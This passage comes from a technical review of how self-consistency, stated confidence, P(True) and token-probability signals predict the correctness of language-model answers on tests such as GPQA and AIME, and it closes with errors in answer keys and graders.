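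An evaluator who used only A could therefore report that written reasoning clearly makes agreement a better guide to correctness, while one who used M would call the evidence borderline. The coupling between A and C may account for some of the difference. Chain of thought raised A by 0.067 on average and mini's majority accuracy from 0.52 to 0.58, so A equaled C on more questions. Higher accuracy can therefore raise the correlation between A and C even if C separates right from wrong majorities no better than before. The study can't show how much of the 0.199 came from this effect, because the prompt also changed C.

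The improvement on GPQA would still be useful for a system that accepts only answers with high agreement. Among mini's majority answers with C of at least 0.8, 39% were wrong with direct answering and 28% with chain of thought. With either prompt, 59% of questions reached this level of agreement.

### Whether a stronger correlation makes M the right label

Ding cites nano's GPQA correlations, 0.12 with A and 0.21 with M, as support for M as "the right target". By the same argument, A would be the right target for mini with chain of thought, where the correlations are 0.54 with A and 0.38 with M. A and M each give the higher correlation six times in the table. A higher correlation can't show that a label is the right target, because the agreement label would always have a correlation of 1.

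Ding's other, much better reason for using M is that a voting system returns the majority answer, so M records whether the user received a correct answer. If the system uses C to decide whether to show that answer or pass the question to a person, the evaluator needs to know how often the majority is right at each level of C.

The low-temperature label is appropriate for a system that returns a separate low-temperature answer. A is useful when the evaluator wants to use C to predict how often the model gets a question right, for example to sort questions by difficulty. Part of the correlation then arises because A equals C whenever the majority is right, so the evaluator should report majority accuracy alongside the correlation.

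### Large majorities that are wrong

In Ding's GPQA results, the full GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did but were no more accurate. The full model's C was at least 0.8 on 77% of the entries, and a system that automatically accepted the majority answer on those would have been wrong 48% of the time (interval 40% to 56%).

High agreement was still some evidence of correctness. GPT-4.1's majority answers were wrong 52% of the time overall, which implies that about 65% were wrong when C was below 0.8. For mini with chain of thought, majority answers were wrong 28% of the time above that threshold and about 62% of the time below it, so the threshold was far more informative for mini.

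| GPQA Diamond | Calibration error of C against M | Share with C ≥ 0.8 | Wrong majorities among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| nano | 0.36 | 50% | 50% |
| mini (compared with nano) | 0.33 | 67% | 43% |
| mini (compared with chain of thought) | 0.30 | 59% | 39% |
| mini (compared with GPT-4.1) | 0.30 | 62% | 36% |
| mini, chain of thought | 0.22 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.41 | 77% | 48% |

Nano's large majorities were wrong slightly more often than GPT-4.1's, but Nano had fewer of them. GPT-4.1 has the highest calibration error. In every row, the calibration error is within 0.02 of average C minus average M, which is 0.89 − 0.48 = 0.41 for GPT-4.1. The calibration errors therefore mainly measure how far agreement exceeds accuracy overall, and contain little information about how well C ranks the questions.

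The ranking was also worse for GPT-4.1 than for mini. Its correlation with M was 0.18 lower on GPQA and 0.26 lower on AIME in Ding's main analysis, and 0.15 and 0.21 lower in the version that resampled questions, which matches the table of correlations. None of the four intervals includes zero. With A as the label, the gaps in the table are 0.23 on GPQA and 0.21 on AIME, so the ranking was worse for GPT-4.1 with either label.

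Many of the errors also recurred. Ding calls an entry confidently wrong if C is at least 0.8 and A is at most 0.3. This is equivalent to a wrong majority with C of at least 0.8, since A can't exceed 0.2 in that case, although Ding describes it as stricter. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every runner who had the question, and on 50% it was for at least one. Part of the agreement comes from the order of the options, and other models sometimes choose the same wrong answers.

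*When Self-Consistency Backfires* also found agreement unreliable on GPQA, where the small models' majority answers could not be trusted even in the group of questions with the highest agreement. The paper has no explanation for this.

Ding suggests that heavy training after the initial training on text may concentrate a model's answers without making them more accurate, but does not test this explanation. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for it by comparing models before and after such training. The comparison uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and a label of 0 or 1, so lower is better. With C as the confidence and M as the label, the score of Mistral-7B rose from 0.183 to 0.216 after training to follow instructions. The score of Olmo-7B rose from 0.202 to 0.239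 after the same kind of training, and then to 0.268 after further training on human preferences. These increases don't isolate overconfidence, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Also, only one model went through the second stage.

Overconfidence makes agreement a poor way to decide when to use a larger model. Ding simulated a system that passed questions with low agreement from a cheaper model to a more expensive one. Its majority accuracy reached at most 0.36, compared with 0.34 for passing questions on at random and 0.40 for always using mini. Always using GPT-4.1 gave only 0.33. (Ding labels these as GPQA results, but they are well below the GPQA accuracies in the first table and close to the averages over both tests.)

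### How far the audit can be trusted

The runners wrote their own prompts and may have shared code. None recorded the exact model version or the time of the run, so some of the variation could come from changes to the models. Ding chose which comparisons to emphasise after earlier analyses of the data, and treats their p-values as descriptive.

To check the effect of the missing versions, Ding repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 and mini on 48 GPQA questions, with 20 outputs per question and both models fixed to their 14 April 2025 versions. Both had a majority accuracy of 0.48, and GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement, with an average C of 0.89 compared with 0.82 for mini. The correlation between C and M was 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for mini, but the interval for the difference (−0.37 to 0.26) includes zero. The rerun supports the finding that GPT-4.1 has higher agreement without higher accuracy,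 but it does not settle whether C also ranks GPT-4.1's answers less well than mini's.

A small check on three of Anthropic's Claude models used the same number of GPQA questions but only ten outputs for each.

| Claude model | Average C | Average M | ρ(C, M) and interval | Calibration error | Wrong majorities among C ≥ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.29 (0.00 to 0.57) | 0.34 | 43% |
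| Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 (0.54 to 0.90) | 0.24 | 20% |
| Opus | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.44 (0.19 to 0.67) | 0.35 | 36% |

Opus, the largest of the three, had the highest agreement but not the highest accuracy. The same was true of GPT-4.1 in its family. However, Sonnet and Opus differ in accuracy by only about two questions out of 48, and the intervals for their correlations overlap. Ding had no access to Anthropic's API and collected the outputs through separate agent sessions, so he could not set the temperature or confirm that the sessions were independent.

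The main study also includes no models trained to reason at length before answering. Its results for GPT-4.1, which the paper calls the frontier model, may not apply to the models that developers use now.

### Comparing ρ with AUROC

Ding calls the correlations weak because none is above 0.6, but whether that is weak depends on how high ρ can go. With M as the label, ρ can't reach 1 unless C has ties, because M has only two values, while the questions have many different ranks on C.

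The limit follows from the link between ρ and AUROC. Suppose an evaluator ranks n questions by C from 1 to n, with no ties, and the majority answer is correct for a share π of them.

1. The average rank of the right majorities exceeds that of the wrong ones by (n/2)(2 · AUROC − 1). With an AUROC of 1 the difference is n/2, and with 0.5 it is zero.
2. The correlation between a label of 0 or 1 and a number is the difference between the number's two group averages, multiplied by the standard deviation of the label and divided by that of the number.
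3. The standard deviation of M is √(π(1 − π)), and for a large n that of the ranks is n/√12.

Together, these steps give

ρ = √(3π(1 − π)) · (2 · AUROC − 1).

For the first key in the six-question example, π is 0.5 and the AUROC is 0.78, which gives a ρ of 0.48. The exact value is slightly higher, at 0.49, because the example has only six questions.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls Spearman correlation and AUROC numerically equivalent for labels of this kind. Their values differ, but they rank confidence signals in the same order on a fixed set of questions and labels if the signals have no ties. *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R^2 via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (2019) also derives a linear relation, but its constants differ because it does not adjust ρ for ties in the yes-or-no outcome.

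Even a perfect signal (AUROC of 1) has a ρ of 0.87 when half of the majorities are right. At GPT-4.1's majority accuracy of 0.17 on AIME, the maximum ρ is 0.65. Ding's highest correlation with M, 0.59 for mini on AIME, is 73% of that entry's maximum of 0.81.

The formula converts Ding's correlations with M to AUROCs of about 0.62 to 0.72 on GPQA and 0.74 to 0.87 on AIME. Ties make these figures slightly too high. If half the questions were tied at full agreement, for example, the estimate for GPT-4.1 on GPQA would fall from 0.62 to 0.61. The signal is therefore weak on GPQA and fairly good on AIME. Ding's general description of the predictor as "weak" obscures this difference.

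### Agreement with reasoning on and off

Althoubi's AUROCs for agreement look much better at first sight than Ding's correlations. They range from about 0.80 to 0.96 for the two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Each figure comes from either MATH-500 or a pool of four other tests: AIME, AMC (another mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The table also gives separate results for GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

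| AUROC of agreement | 8B, reasoning on | 8B, off | 32B, reasoning on | 32B, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.956 |
| Four other tests, pooled | 0.805 | 0.869 | 0.830 | 0.893 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.773 | 0.772 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.723 | 0.852 | 0.771 | 0.868 |

On GPQA Diamond, the AUROCs for Althoubi's eight model configurations range from 0.605 to 0.800, which includes the converted range of 0.62 to 0.72 for Ding's models. The two studies therefore largely agree on the one test where they can be compared directly, even though Ding reports "weak" correlations and Althoubi reports AUROCs mostly above 0.7.

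A high AUROC can also go with a low ρ when most answers are right. Assuming no ties, an AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to a ρ of 0.73 if half of the answers are right, 0.44 if 90% are and 0.29 if 96% are. On MATH-500, where Qwen3 with reasoning is right about 96% of the time, many questions will be tied because all eight outputs agree. If 80% of questions were tied, the ρ of 0.29 would rise to about 0.41, which is still low.

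Pooling can also raise the AUROC, because differences in C between easy and hard tests then help separate correct answers from incorrect ones. All four pooled figures are higher than the separate figures for GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The effect could be larger with reasoning off, since the smaller model's accuracy then ranges from 19% on AIME to 76% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 63% to 90% across the four tests with reasoning on. The mix of tests may therefore explain some of the advantage of switching reasoning off in the pooled results.

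The separate results show no consistent effect of reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, the figures with reasoning on and off are practically the same. On MMLU-Pro, agreement was clearly a better signal with reasoning off. The 8-billion-parameter model's intervals on that test do not overlap (0.665 to 0.794 with reasoning and 0.805 to 0.893 without), although Althoubi writes that no single test separates the two modes. AUROC was higher with reasoning off on only three of the five tests. When Althoubi compared the four configurations with reasoning to the four without, those with reasoning scored very slightly higher.

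The paper does not specify whether it computes these AUROCs with each output's key label or with M. In the six-question example with the first key, the AUROC of C is 0.64 for single outputs and 0.78 for majority answers, so the choice could also affect the figures.

### Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions

Althoubi argues that guessing limits the AUROC on multiple-choice tests, because a signal that comes only from the model's output cannot tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Let a be the model's accuracy and r the chance of a lucky guess, 0.25 with four options. If the model knows the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, then

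s = (a − r)/(1 − r), and the highest possible AUROC is s/a + ½(1 − s)r/a.

The first part counts the right answers the model knew, which a perfect signal would rank above every wrong answer. The second counts the lucky guesses, which such a signal would rank above a wrong answer only half the time. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, with an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA Diamond, s is 0.18 and the limit is 0.735, so its measured AUROC of 0.605 is closer to the best possible result than it appears. All 16 of Althoubi's results for multiple-choice tests are below their limits by at least 0.094.

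The formula isn't a strict limit, but it is a useful reminder that results from different tests aren't directly comparable. Suppose a model is always right on half of the questions and never right on the other half, where its outputs scatter over the three wrong options. Its accuracy is 0.5 and the formula gives a limit of 0.83, yet with enough outputs C would separate the two halves almost perfectly. This example contradicts Althoubi's argument that partial knowledge could only lower the limit. His collision results also show that wrong outputs aren't spread evenly, since two of them matched 61% to 77% of the time on GPQA Diamond, while even guessing over three wrong options would give 33%.

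### Other ways to score agreement

C ignores how the outputs outside the majority are distributed. Lyu and colleagues compared it with two scores that use this information:

- The **gap score** is the share of the most frequent answer minus the share of the second most frequent.
- The **entropy score** is 1 + Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ)/log(u), where pᵢ is the share of answer i and u the number of different answers. It is higher when the votes are less evenly spread.

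| Split of ten votes | C | Gap score | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The gap score is the smallest possible difference in A between a right and a wrong majority. If the majority is right, A equals C, and if it is wrong, A is at most the share of the second most common answer.

The entropy score divides by log(u), so a split of 5 and 5 and a set of ten different answers both score 0, although C is 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. When all outputs agree, the formula divides zero by zero, so a program has to set the score to 1 as a special case.

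Lyu and colleagues tested the three scores on eleven models and nine reasoning datasets, with 40 outputs per question at a temperature of 0.4 and M as the label. No score was best for every model. C had the lowest Brier score for OpenAI's Codex (0.151, compared with 0.159 for the gap and 0.175 for entropy) and for most of the open models. For GPT-4, the three were almost equal, at 0.119 for C, 0.114 for the gap and 0.116 for entropy. Entropy was best for GPT-3.5-turbo, at 0.205, compared with 0.207 for the gap and 0.221 for C. In almost all cases, the three scores did better than the models' stated confidence or token probabilities.

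Despite these differences, the three scores can rank answers equally well. When the outputs contain only two different answers, as with yes-or-no questions, all three scores rise together, so they give the same ranking and the same AUROC. Their Brier scores still differ because their values do. For a split of 9 and 1, C is 0.9, the gap is 0.8 and the entropy score is 0.53. If the majority is right, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.22.

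A usable score seems to require fairly few outputs. For GPT-3.5-turbo with chain of thought, the Brier score improved with more outputs on three of four datasets, but most of the gain came from the first three to five, and the score levelled off after 15 to 20. The models in this study are old, and its results on easier reasoning tasks may not carry over to GPQA.

Althoubi also measured the entropy of the eight sampled answers on newer models. Entropy's AUROC, averaged over the five tests, was between 0.828 and 0.879 for all eight configurations, and it was at least 0.599 on each test. Plain agreement had AUROCs of 0.845 to 0.898 when the five tests were pooled. Since pooling can raise an AUROC, the two ranges do not show which score is better.

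## Other confidence signals, across questions and within one question

Self-consistency C has one value per question, so it can help predict which questions a model gets right, but not which of ten outputs on the same question to trust. Most other confidence signals have a separate value for each output and could in principle do both. A signal that does one well may be useless for the other. Its measured quality also depends on whether the signal and the label refer to the same answer.

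### How evaluators obtain the signals

**Stated confidence** is the model's written rating of its own output. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) let the model finish its reasoning and answer, then added a short prompt asking it to rate that output, either from 0 to 100 or as 0 or 1. Other studies ask for the answer and the rating in one reply.

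**P(True)**, which Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022, is the probability a model gives the word "True" when asked whether an answer is right. Taubenfeld and colleagues use the token "1" instead. Two models that give "1" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.99 would both usually write 1, so P(True) preserves a difference that the written rating loses.

**Token probabilities** come from the generation of the output itself. Taubenfeld and colleagues take the geometric mean over all n tokens of the reasoning and the answer:

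response probability = [p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(xₙ)]^(1/n), where each p is conditional on the question and the tokens before it.

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71. Without the exponent 1/n, long outputs would almost always score lower than short ones.

On a multiple-choice question, the **token margin** is the log-probability of the answer letter the model wrote minus that of the most likely other letter. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the written letter has a probability of 0.9 and the most likely other letter has 0.09, the margin is 2.3 nats. A margin of 10 nats means the written letter is about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

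A confidence signal averaged over a whole output contains very little information about the answer token. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* measured token entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens, in 2,560 outputs from Qwen2.5-7B. The average was 0.2232 nats over the whole output, 0.2237 without the answer token and 0.0536 at the answer token. Outputs from this model averaged 602 tokens, so the overall figure mostly reflected how predictable the wording was.

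### Matching the signal to the label

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) require every score and the correctness label to refer to the same answer. This rule is easy to break with sampled outputs, because M scores the majority answer while most signals rate a single output.

| Signal | Answer that it rates | Matching label |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency C | The majority answer | M |
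| Stated confidence or token margin of one output | The answer in that output | That output's key label |
| P(True) | Whichever answer the evaluator shows the model | Whether that answer matches the key |
| Mean of the stated confidences of K outputs | A mixture of the K answers | Sample accuracy A |

The ten-vote question has six outputs for W, three for X and one for Y, and the key is W. Suppose the model states a confidence of 0.9 in each W output and 0.2 in each of the other four. These are good ratings, and their calibration error against the key labels is 0.14. M is 1 for the whole question, so measured against M, the low ratings of the four wrong outputs count as underconfidence and the error is 0.38.

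A fraction 1 − C of the outputs give an answer other than the majority answer. For GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA Diamond, C averaged about 0.8, so about a fifth of the time a randomly chosen output would rate a different answer from the one M scores.

Ding compared three signals on 50 GPQA questions with this model, using M as the label. P(True) was measured for the majority answer, which is also the answer M labels. The model wrote a confidence rating alongside each of ten answers, and the stated confidence was the mean of those ratings. If the answers differed, the mean combined ratings of different answers.

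| Signal | Questions with a readable value | ρ with M and interval | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50 | 0.31 (0.05 to 0.57) | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | 39 | 0.21 (−0.10 to 0.49) | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 50 | 0.19 (−0.10 to 0.45) | 0.39 |
| Average of the signals' ranks | 50 | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.55) | 0.13 |

C has the highest correlation, but the intervals are far too wide to rank the signals. If half of the majority answers were right, the correlations for the three separate signals would correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.68, 0.62 and 0.61. Stated confidence did best on another measure, the average error rate as a system accepts more questions, starting with the most confident (0.30, compared with 0.44 for C). However, the 0.30 figure covers only the 39 questions with readable ratings, which Ding calls a favourable subset.

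The combined signal's low calibration error is less impressive than it looks. If the ranks run from 0 to 1, they average one half however confident the model was, and mini's majority accuracy on GPQA was also close to one half in Ding's main study. On AIME, the model gave readable ratings on only three of 50 questions, and P(True) had a correlation of 0.12.

A June 2026 preprint, *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, reports an AUROC of 0.47 for P(True), slightly worse than chance. It divided 128 outputs per question into 16 groups of eight and scored each group on whether its majority letter was right. The majority letter was right in 35.4% of all 192,512 groups, but in 32.1% of the quarter with the highest P(True). The paper concludes that P(True) is anti-correlated with correctness and attributes this to the small model (Qwen3-1.7B) and the high temperature (1.5).

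In the same results, P(True) averaged over the eight outputs in each group has an AUROC of 0.614. The paper does not define the "raw" score, which has an AUROC of 0.47. If it is a rating of one output from the group, that output may not have given the majority letter, but such a mismatch would usually move the AUROC towards 0.5, not below it.

Averaging is also unlikely to explain the reversal. If the raw score were one of eight interchangeable scores, their mean would have the same covariance with correctness, so a negative relation would normally stay negative after averaging. Very skewed scores could be an exception, because AUROC depends on ranks. The AUROC of 0.47 is therefore weak evidence against P(True) in general. Agreement within the group did better than either version, with an AUROC of about 0.70.

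### Ranking questions and choosing between outputs

M and A have one value per question, so they can only be used to test how a signal ranks questions. Key labels for single outputs can also be used to test whether it picks the right output among several for the same question. Pooling outputs from all questions mixes the two tests.

Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each and gets eight outputs right on the easy question and two on the hard one. A signal marks each output "sure" or "unsure".

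| | Right outputs marked sure | Wrong outputs marked sure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| Hard question | 1 of 2 | 4 of 8 | 0 |
| Pooled | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | +0.30 |

On either question, a right output is no more likely to be marked sure than a wrong one. The pooled difference is positive only because outputs on the easy question are marked sure more often, and most of the right outputs come from that question. This signal could help a system decide which question to pass to a person, but it couldn't improve the choice between two conflicting answers to the same question.

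With many questions, a pooled AUROC contains almost no information about that choice. The AUROC compares every right output with every wrong one, and most of these pairs come from different questions. For n questions with K outputs each, the share of pairs from the same question is

mean of A(1 − A) / (n · Ā(1 − Ā)), where Ā is the average of A.

The mean of A(1 − A) cannot exceed Ā(1 − Ā), so the share is at most 1/n. It is 32% in the example and at most 0.5% for the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

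Conversely, pooled AUROC can understate how well a signal separates right from wrong outputs within a question. Suppose a signal always scores right outputs slightly above wrong ones on the same question, but its average score varies widely between questions for reasons unrelated to accuracy. On 200 questions, each with half of its outputs right, its pooled AUROC would be only slightly above 0.5, although the highest-scoring output on every question would be right.

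Taubenfeld and colleagues drew this distinction in 2025 with a similar thought experiment. A model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and every output gets a confidence of 0.95 on an easy question and 0.05 on a hard one. The signal is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between outputs to the same question, because they all have the same confidence. They propose *within-question discrimination* (WQD), the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong output to the same question in which the right one has the higher confidence.

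The tests covered four signals on nine models with 2 to 123 billion parameters and four sets of maths, knowledge and reasoning questions, with 30 outputs per question. The table also gives the reduction in outputs from using each signal to weight a vote of ten, relative to a plain majority vote with the same accuracy.

| Signal | WQD | Saving in outputs | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
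| P(True) | 62.3% | 46% | 0.030 | 0.182 |
| Response probability | 59.0% | 31% | 0.090 | 0.192 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 30% | 0.046 | 0.173 |
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 10% | 0.005 | 0.187 |

The rating of 0 or 1 was the best-calibrated signal but the least useful for voting. Ranking the four signals by WQD gave the same order as ranking them by savings. With only four signals, a random order would match the savings one time in 24. The comparison covers calibration error and the Brier score but not pooled AUROC, so it doesn't show how well a pooled ranking measure would have predicted the savings.

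The printed formula for WQD gives no credit for ties. A rating of 0 or 1 must produce many ties, yet it scores 52.2%, which suggests that the calculation counted each tie as half, as AUROC does. If so, 50% is chance, and even P(True) picks the wrong output in more than a third of pairs.

WQD also gives more weight to questions whose outputs are evenly split between right and wrong. A question with 15 right and 15 wrong outputs contributes 225 pairs, and one with 1 right and 29 wrong contributes 29. This suits a measure meant for voting, because a close vote is the easiest to change.

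### A token margin scored both ways

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* evaluates the token margin on the same outputs both across questions and within each question, a distinction it credits to Taubenfeld and colleagues. The author sampled a new set of outputs from Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA Diamond and counted how often the margin exceeded 10 nats.

| | Right outputs minus wrong outputs, share above 10 nats | 95% interval |
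|---|---|---|
| Pooled over 198 questions | +0.0586 | +0.0160 to +0.0994 |
| Within a question, averaged over 186 questions | −0.0142 | −0.0501 to +0.0215 |

In the pooled data, 82.0% of the 4,134 right outputs had a margin above 10 nats, compared with 76.2% of the 8,210 wrong ones. The within-question comparison leaves out two questions with only right outputs and ten with only wrong ones, because it needs at least one of each. It also gives every question the same weight, while the pooled figure gives every output the same weight. These differences could account for part of the gap between the estimates. Still, the upper end of the within-question interval is well below the pooled difference of +0.0586, so any advantage for right outputs on the same question is probably much smaller than that.

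The pooled signal is also weak. For a signal with two values, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference in shares, which gives 0.53 for the pooled data. The same conversion gives 0.49 for the average within-question difference, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.51. The full margin could do somewhat better than a single threshold at 10 nats. The provider returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so 261 outputs have only a lower bound on the margin, but including them did not change the pattern.

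The margin is nearly always huge, so it can do little to separate outputs. On 69 questions held out of earlier analyses, outputs that disagreed with the majority answer had a median margin of at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one. At least 75.5% of these outputs had margins above 10 nats. The paper infers that the written reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes the letter, so the letter's probability mainly shows that the model is following its own reasoning.

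If that is right, a signal that uses the reasoning could still work within a question. The paper cites an experiment by Iwase and colleagues (2026), who cut off a piece of reasoning partway and let the model write the rest again. Correct reasoning led back to its original answer more often than incorrect reasoning did. The within-question AUROC was above chance in all 20 combinations of model and test, ranging from 0.54 to 0.80. However, those were reasoning models, unlike Qwen2.5-7B. The margin result comes from one model on one test, and its author didn't try the margin in a voting rule.

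### Using confidence to weight the vote

A weighted vote gives each output a weight and picks the answer with the largest total. Taubenfeld and colleagues compute the weights with the softmax formula, using the confidences in place of the token scores. The T in this formula is separate from the sampling temperature. A very large T makes the weights equal and gives the plain majority vote, while a very small T gives nearly all the weight to the most confident output. The best T differs between signals, so choosing it requires some questions with an answer key. The study used 10% of its data for this.

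With P(True), a weighted vote of ten outputs matched the accuracy of a plain vote of 18.6 on average, so it needed 46% fewer outputs. When both votes used ten outputs, the weighted vote's accuracy was only 1.1% higher in relative terms, because extra outputs add little accuracy once a vote has ten.

Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on all eight of its model configurations and all five tests, and found no reliable gain. None of the 280 combinations beat the plain majority vote after correction for multiple comparisons. Before correction, five did, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

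A weighted vote rarely changes the majority answer, partly because a minority answer needs a higher average weight to make up for having fewer outputs. If six outputs give W and three give X, X wins only if its outputs have more than twice the average weight of W's.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Changing 1.5% of answers, with 56.3% of the changed answers correct, can raise accuracy by at most 0.84 points. A gain that small would be very hard to detect in Althoubi's separate tests, which have 83 to 500 questions each. Taubenfeld and colleagues averaged over nine models and about 17,000 questions, so they could measure a much smaller effect. However, their models are older, and none corresponds to any of Althoubi's reasoning configurations.

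A confidence signal can also reverse direction. Althoubi found that, for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a higher log-probability of the answer predicted a right answer when reasoning was off and a wrong one when it was on. A developer who chose a confidence threshold with reasoning off could therefore accept the worse answers after turning reasoning on.

### Prompts and wording

Kim and Kang show that the prompt can determine which confidence signal looks better, even when the answers and labels stay the same. They collected one answer per question, along with the model's stated confidence, from five open models on four question-answering datasets. They then recomputed the probability of the same answer tokens after different prompts.

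When the answer was scored after the bare question, its token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. The token AUROC was 0.757 when the answer was scored after the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The average token probability also rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so a threshold chosen with one prompt would not work with the other.

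Most of the change came from the instruction. When the prompt asked only for a short guess, token probabilities and stated confidence were almost equally good (token AUROC was 0.019 higher). This may be because a chat model given a bare question often starts with a full sentence, so the probability of a short answer partly measures the model's style. For a voting system, the natural choice is to read the probabilities after the same prompt that produced the votes.

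Stated confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. Kim and Kang supplied the answers and had the models write only the probability. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with several accepted spellings per answer, the models gave the dataset's main spelling 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative listed, although both were correct. The main spelling also matched the models' own correct answers in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative.

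The reference answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question, about half the difference between two spellings. It had higher confidence in 32% of pairs, equal confidence in 46%, and lower confidence in 22%. Counting each tie as half, the reference answer had the higher confidence 55% of the time. This is close to the WQD of 56.1% for ratings from 0 to 100, although one study used supplied answers and the other used the model's own outputs.

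On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than it gave another model's wrong answer, and about as much as it gave the reference answer. The prompt did not show who had written either answer.

### Confidence as commitment

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence predicts what it will do with an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. In the first phase, the model answered a question and then rated its confidence in a separate step, with no information about the second phase. In the second phase, it was shown its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know".

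The main experiment used four models without extended reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. They answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and a version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. For each signal, Kumaran computed one AUROC for predicting the later decision and another for predicting correctness.

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Median gap (decision minus correctness) |
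|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten labelled levels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 |
| Probability of the chosen option | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 |

The median for the 0-to-100 scale leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, which rated over 98% of its answers at 100.

Stated confidence could predict the decision to show an answer better than it predicts correctness, even if it contained only evidence about the answer. Suppose that the model shows an answer whenever its confidence exceeds some level. Confidence would then predict the decision almost perfectly, but it would predict correctness poorly if the evidence behind it was poor. To account for this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision but was close to chance at predicting correctness. In Gemma 4, shifting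 the model's internal activity along a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often it withheld answers.

These are all comparisons across questions, because each model gave one answer per question. They don't show whether stated confidence is higher for a model's majority answer than for its other answers to the same question. If it is, the agreement label would make the signal look better than it is. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, and let d be the probability that a majority output has a higher confidence than a minority output. Against the agreement labels, the within-question AUROC is d. Against the key labels, it is d when the majority is right and 1 − d when it is wrong. With a share π of right majorities, the average over questions is

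0.5 + (2π − 1)(d − 0.5).

If d is 0.8, the agreement labels give an AUROC of 0.8 however many majorities are right. The key labels give 0.65 if three quarters of the majorities are right, 0.50 if half are, and 0.44 if 40% are. On a hard test, the signal could therefore look good when scored without a key while favouring wrong outputs. This would not happen with every signal. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports that token margins were as large for outputs that disagreed with the majority as for those that agreed, so d for the token margin would be about 0.5.

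Psychologists have found the corresponding pattern in people. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers: The Consensuality Principle*, gave participants two-choice general-knowledge questions and asked how confident they were in their answers. Confidence was higher for the answer that most participants chose. Right answers therefore came with more confidence than wrong ones on questions that most people got right, and with less on questions that most people got wrong. An evaluator who scored answers by agreement with the majority would find confidence informative on both kinds of question.

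## When the answer key or the grader is wrong

Scoring against an answer key can give a correct output a label of 0, or give a wrong output or a lucky guess a label of 1. Tests of accuracy and confidence usually treat these labels as the truth, so the errors change a model's score and can change which confidence signal looks best.

### Four ways a label can mislead

Suppose a question asks when two governments signed a treaty, and the right answer is 12 October 1998.

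| Fault | Example | Effect on the key labels |
|---|---|---|
| The key is wrong | The test's makers recorded 12 October 1989 | Right outputs get 0, and outputs that repeat the makers' mistake get 1 |
| The key is incomplete | The governments signed two treaties, and the key lists only one date | Outputs with the other date get 0 |
| The grader misjudges a match | A rule that compares strings rejects "Oct. 12, 1998" | Right outputs get 0 (a lenient grader can also give wrong outputs 1) |
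| The model guesses right | It picks the right date from four options without knowing it | The output gets 1, although the model didn't know the answer |

A defective question can have the same effect as a wrong key. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked six physics tests. One problem asked for the energy of a quantum magnet without defining its spin operators. Two common conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so no single key could be right for both. The physicists also found grader errors. The automatic grader for PHYBench, one of the six tests, gave no credit for P/(3√6), even though it equals the key, √6P/18.

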